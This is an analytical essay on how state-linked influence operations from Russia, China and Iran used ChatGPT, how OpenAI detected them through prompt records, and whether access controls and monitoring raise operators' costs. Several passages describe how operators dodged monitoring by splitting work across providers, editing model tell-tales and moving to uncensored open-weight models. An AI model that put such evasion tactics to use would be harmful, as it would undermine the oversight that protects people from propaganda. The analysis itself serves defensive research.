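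The three highest-rated operations of 2026 all used a false front, meaning an invented institution or author that hides who is behind a message. The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong person. Kate Hooper and two colleagues at the Migration Policy Institute wrote one of the copied articles, about migration. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used Howell's photograph.

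*OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of the experts listed on the institute's site had died before the institute existed. Another listed expert, George Washington University professor Susan Ariel Aaronson, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with it. At least three experts from the Council on Foreign Relations had never heard of it. The institute insists that it is genuine. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Few people saw most of the posts, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

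The Russian operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its operators controlled the centre through an invented person, "Mia Clark", and hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith. Much of what the centre published appeared to be these employees' original research. The wider campaign attacked Ukraine's reputation and tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the resulting stories spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials rebutted them. OpenAI saw signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, a reported successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had financed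 the Internet Research Agency.

Dark Clark's Category 5 rating comes from a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima from a fake address of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as an independence leader, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet, Extra, reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

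The operators of the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 articles under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 of them, by NBC's count. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles. A post on Daily Kos, an American site, meant less than some other placements because it appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without review. The operators also generated batches of comments for social media, which attracted little attention.

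### Copying and hired writers

The 2023 report argued that language models would remove the need to plagiarise or hire freelancers, both of which had exposed earlier operations. The Burke Institute and Dark Clark continued these practices while already using ChatGPT.

Cost may be part of the explanation. Copying an article is even cheaper than generating one, and the text is already good. But both operations sought more than text. The Burke Institute was meant to look like a home for serious scholars, and real papers with real names helped. Dark Clark's employees could interview local experts and represent the centre to people who might have distrusted a website with nobody behind it. The 2023 argument covered only the prose that hired writers produce, but they can also supply contacts and credibility.

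The Burke operators did not always use AI, even where it would have helped. One article on the site called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. ChatGPT would almost certainly have translated the term correctly. OpenAI thinks a Slavic speaker drafted some of the site's articles and had them machine-translated.

The prediction was more accurate in other cases. DC Weekly stopped copying articles word for word as soon as it had a language model, though it still took its facts and quotations from other people's reporting. The Iranian operators polished their own articles with ChatGPT, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they hired outside writers. Models can replace copied or commissioned prose, but the 2023 report was wrong to suggest that operators would no longer have a reason to use either.

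### How much of Dark Clark's reach came from AI?

AI probably contributed very little to the Peruvian hoax. OpenAI said that in most cases it did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. They mainly used the models to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. The published accounts of the hoax include no claim that ChatGPT wrote the email to the schools. Even if it did, the group could easily have written a short official letter in Spanish without AI, especially since it employed people in Latin America. The hoax worked because of the supposed sender's authority and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

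It is also unclear how much the operators planned. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' reports can't be trusted on their own. Extra's story confirms that an event took place, but not that anyone in Moscow expected a politician in Poland to react to it. The operators may also have used other companies' models, which OpenAI could not have seen, so AI could have contributed more, but there is no evidence that it did.

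AI probably contributed more to the Iranian articles, even though they received a lower rating. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that ChatGPT helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an operation like this would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. Nobody has tested his judgement by showing editors the drafts from before ChatGPT polished them.

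## Did AI make operations harder to find, and did access controls stop them?

The last of the seven predictions was that propaganda would become harder to discover once varied wording replaced copypasta. Copypasta was common from 2014 to 2016, when operators often ran large networks of automated accounts and struggled to write enough for all of them.

Copypasta, the same text posted repeatedly, was already a less useful clue by 2023. Twitter had changed its trending algorithm to give less weight to automated accounts, and Goldstein and colleagues noted that some well-funded state operators had since moved from copypasta to carefully developed personas. The prediction therefore mattered most for operators who still relied on volume.

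Operators who used ChatGPT got varied text, but they also gave OpenAI a record of every prompt and response, which no social media platform has.

### Matching prompts to posts

The clearest example is in OpenAI's February 2026 report, which describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. Anyone looking only at X would have seen six accounts making six different remarks. Investigators also matched four posts from another batch to four Telegram accounts. Two of the posts quoted the other two, so one user's text looked like several people sharing each other's views.

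The 2023 report had proposed a version of this method, in which AI companies would store their models' outputs and platforms would send them suspicious posts to check. If a post matched, the company could search for the same user's other outputs and lead the platform to accounts it had missed. Goldstein and colleagues thought AI companies might prefer this to strict vetting because it would put off fewer customers and because operators would not know exactly how it worked.

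They also saw that an operator can defeat a search for exact text by changing a few words, and that investigators cannot search encrypted chats. Some operators do edit the text. In "No Bell", an operation from Russia that placed articles on African news sites, someone removed the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, which left a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian site. OpenAI recognised the article anyway. Heavier rewriting would be harder to match, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it OpenAI misses.

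A match shows where a text came from, but not who controls the account that posted it. OpenAI could not establish how the Rybar user's tweets reached the six accounts, some of which also posted material that OpenAI's models had not generated.

Prompts can reveal how an operation works as well as what it posts. In the "Trolling Stone" operation, users in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Dark Clark's internal reports, according to NPR, gave details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Similarly, the International Burke Institute's AI-written promotional posts led OpenAI to a website whose articles had not come from OpenAI's models.

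### Finding operations without the prompts

Goldstein and colleagues expected investigators to rely on other signals once copypasta became rare, and some evidence suggests they can. In late 2025, a set of fake accounts on X claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Their posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine. It instead linked them to the Tech and Tariffs operation by their behaviour. They repeatedly reposted that operation's accounts, and accounts from both groups, all new and with few or no followers, quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help.

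Careless use of AI even produced a new kind of copypasta. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message in 2023.

The prediction was right about the text, but in the cases OpenAI has published, it was wrong that operations would be harder to find. By using a monitored model, these operators created evidence that would not otherwise have existed. The record can't show whether AI made other operations harder to find, because it doesn't include those that escaped detection.

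### The case for access controls

Finding an operation is different from denying it a model. Goldstein and colleagues listed several limits that a provider could set:

- Vetting. Customers would state their purpose and lose access if they departed from it. OpenAI first did this with GPT-3, but had switched to faster, more automated sign-up by the end of 2021.
- Trusted customers. A provider could serve only known companies and research organisations. Huawei seems to have planned this for its PanGu-α model.
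- Limits on applications. Customers could not build products, such as chatbots, that let strangers send the model any text they liked.
- Limits on volume. A provider could cap each user's output or review unusually heavy use. This would slow a mass-commenting campaign, but not one that needs a few articles.
- Restrictions on requests. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, tried to reject political prompts.

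The first two were unrealistic for a product like ChatGPT, which anyone can sign up for. OpenAI does refuse service in China and Russia, but operators there reached ChatGPT by disguising their location. That left mostly monitoring, bans and the model's refusals.

The 2023 report described access controls as a collective action problem, because each provider loses customers by being strict and operators can move to whichever provider is least strict. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 had agreed on some guidelines in 2022, but it was too early to tell whether others would follow. Strict controls would also concentrate power in a few companies and could shut out people with legitimate uses.

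The problem remains even when several providers have rules, because an operator can divide the work among them so that each company sees only its own part. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The user also asked ChatGPT to alter a picture that had apparently come from Gemini, and the altered version became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

Controls also fail if operators can download a model that is about as good and as easy to use, because they can then generate text however well providers cooperate. The 2023 report accepted this but argued that controls could still cost operators money as long as the best monitored models were clearly better than the best open ones.

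### What monitoring costs an operator

Musser estimated how much money that would be. Suppose each draft has a probability d of getting the operator banned, and it costs F to regain access. As before, the operator needs n posts and can use a share p of the drafts. That takes n/p drafts, so the expected cost of bans is

(n/p)·d·F

Musser assumed that a ban takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. At the midpoints of the ranges for time and wages, each ban costs the operator about $6.84. In a campaign of ten million posts with 75% of drafts usable, the operator generates about 13.3 million drafts. If one draft in a thousand leads to a ban, the bans cost about $91,000, which is small compared with the roughly $3 million the operator saves by using the model. If one in a hundred does, they cost about $910,000.

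In Musser's simulations, monitoring removes the whole saving from using AI when about 4% of drafts lead to a ban, with a plausible range of 0.9% to 12%. At 4%, an operator would get 25 drafts, on average, before being banned and having to start again. To ban operators that quickly, a provider would have to recognise propaganda almost at once, from short comments that often look like those of ordinary users.

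This calculation assumes that the operator would otherwise write by hand. If an open-weight model is available, monitoring can't cost the operator more than switching to that model would. Musser estimated this maximum at $740,000, with a range of $44,000 to $3 million, if 70% of the open model's drafts were usable, compared with 75% of the monitored model's. In another scenario, where the open model performed 90% as well as the monitored one, the maximum was under $250,000.

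The $740,000 estimate looks too high on Musser's own assumptions. The weaker model would require about 950,000 more drafts over the campaign, so the estimate works out to 78 cents per extra draft. Musser's average cost for a post written by hand is 44 cents, and reviewing is faster than writing. The lower figure fits the equation better. Even at $740,000, the operator would keep about three quarters of the saving.

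Switching from a monitored model to an open one has a fixed cost, which gives smaller operations a reason to stay where they can be monitored. In one of Musser's examples, an operator spends $600 adapting an open model to match a monitored one that catches one draft in a thousand. The operator recovers that cost only after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would be cheaper than adapting one only above about 410 million posts, even if all of its drafts were usable, compared with 85% of the adapted model's.

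Musser also warned that propagandists might choose the method that was easiest to adopt rather than the cheapest, or give up on language models after a refusal or a quick ban. The June 2026 cases fit the first possibility, since two Chinese operations used ChatGPT even though they could have downloaded capable Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why, but convenience may have done more than cost to keep access controls relevant.

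### A refusal in practice

A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows what one refusal achieved. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
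- sending complaints about her stance on immigration to Japanese politicians, from email accounts posing as foreign residents
- stirring up anger over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

The second part resembles the flooding of officials that the 2023 report warned about, but there is no evidence that anyone sent the complaints.

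ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead with five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so at least some of the pictures probably came from another company's tool or an open model.

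The refusal denied the operators one source of help but did not stop them. Their campaign did poorly. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, most of the posts on X had no engagement, and the first version of the hashtag was awkward Japanese, which the operators seem to have corrected in November. Account removals probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and operations that did get text from ChatGPT often did just as badly.

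Monitoring achieved more, because it revealed campaigns run without OpenAI's models. The user regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on these campaigns, which Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". One report mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal information. The same words were in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. Another report described a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023.

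Preventing misuse can conflict with learning about it. If OpenAI had banned the user after the first refused request, it would not have seen the later report on the Takaichi campaign. Goldstein and colleagues treated monitoring mainly as a way to catch and remove operators, but in this case it was mainly useful for learning about work done elsewhere.

The user also described that other work. According to one report, 300 operators in the user's province ran influence operations. According to another, teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. The reports described uses of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm any of this, and officials have reasons to exaggerate in such reports. By the user's figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments,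 which is more believable because it is unflattering.

### Models beyond monitoring

Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that some operators have moved to models nobody else can monitor. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. The same year, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had built a system to profile people and generate propaganda tailored to them. CopyCop is the stronger evidence because its sites were publishing the models' output. The GoLaxy documents show what the company wanted to build or sell, but not how well the system worked.

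CopyCop's choice is what Musser's analysis would predict for a large publisher, and adapting a free model is far cheaper than building one. It also confirms that the main condition for access controls no longer holds. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the leading closed ones, and the gap matters even less for propaganda, because an operator who needs ten-word comments gains little from a model that is better at mathematics or programming.

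Bans can still hurt operators who have no replacement model ready, as A2Z's long silence in 2024 suggests. The 2023 report was right that operators could get around access controls if good open models existed. It left open whether they could switch without losing capability, but they now appear able to do so for short posts and routine articles.

### Coordination and the other proposals

Goldstein and colleagues called the American response to influence operations "fractured" and wanted AI companies, platforms, researchers and government to work together more closely. Companies have done some of this. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and Meta banned the Facebook pages that had posted its content. Each company had evidence the other lacked. OpenAI had the prompts and the Russian instructions that the user attributed to a manager, and Meta could see who ran the pages.

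Public and academic capacity to find influence operations shrank. In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three institutions behind the 2023 report, wound down its research on elections and disinformation, and DiResta left. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 when its legal authority expired. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department shut the Global Engagement Center's successor that April.

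Cooperation therefore depends more on what companies choose to share and publish. Losing outside researchers matters because they can find what a company misses and correct its mistakes, as VIGINUM and others did with Stop News. Studying operations that use open-weight models also requires outside researchers, since no provider holds the prompts.

The report's other technical proposals have not filled that gap. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. It could in principle identify text from an open model too, but Musser noted in 2023 that users could easily remove the existing kinds. Provenance standards attach a signed record of origin to a file, but copying the text out of the file leaves the record behind.

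The 2023 report listed norms against AI propaganda as an unknown. The cases from Russia, China and Iran, and the firms among OpenAI's banned users, provide no evidence that such norms have taken hold among states or marketing firms.
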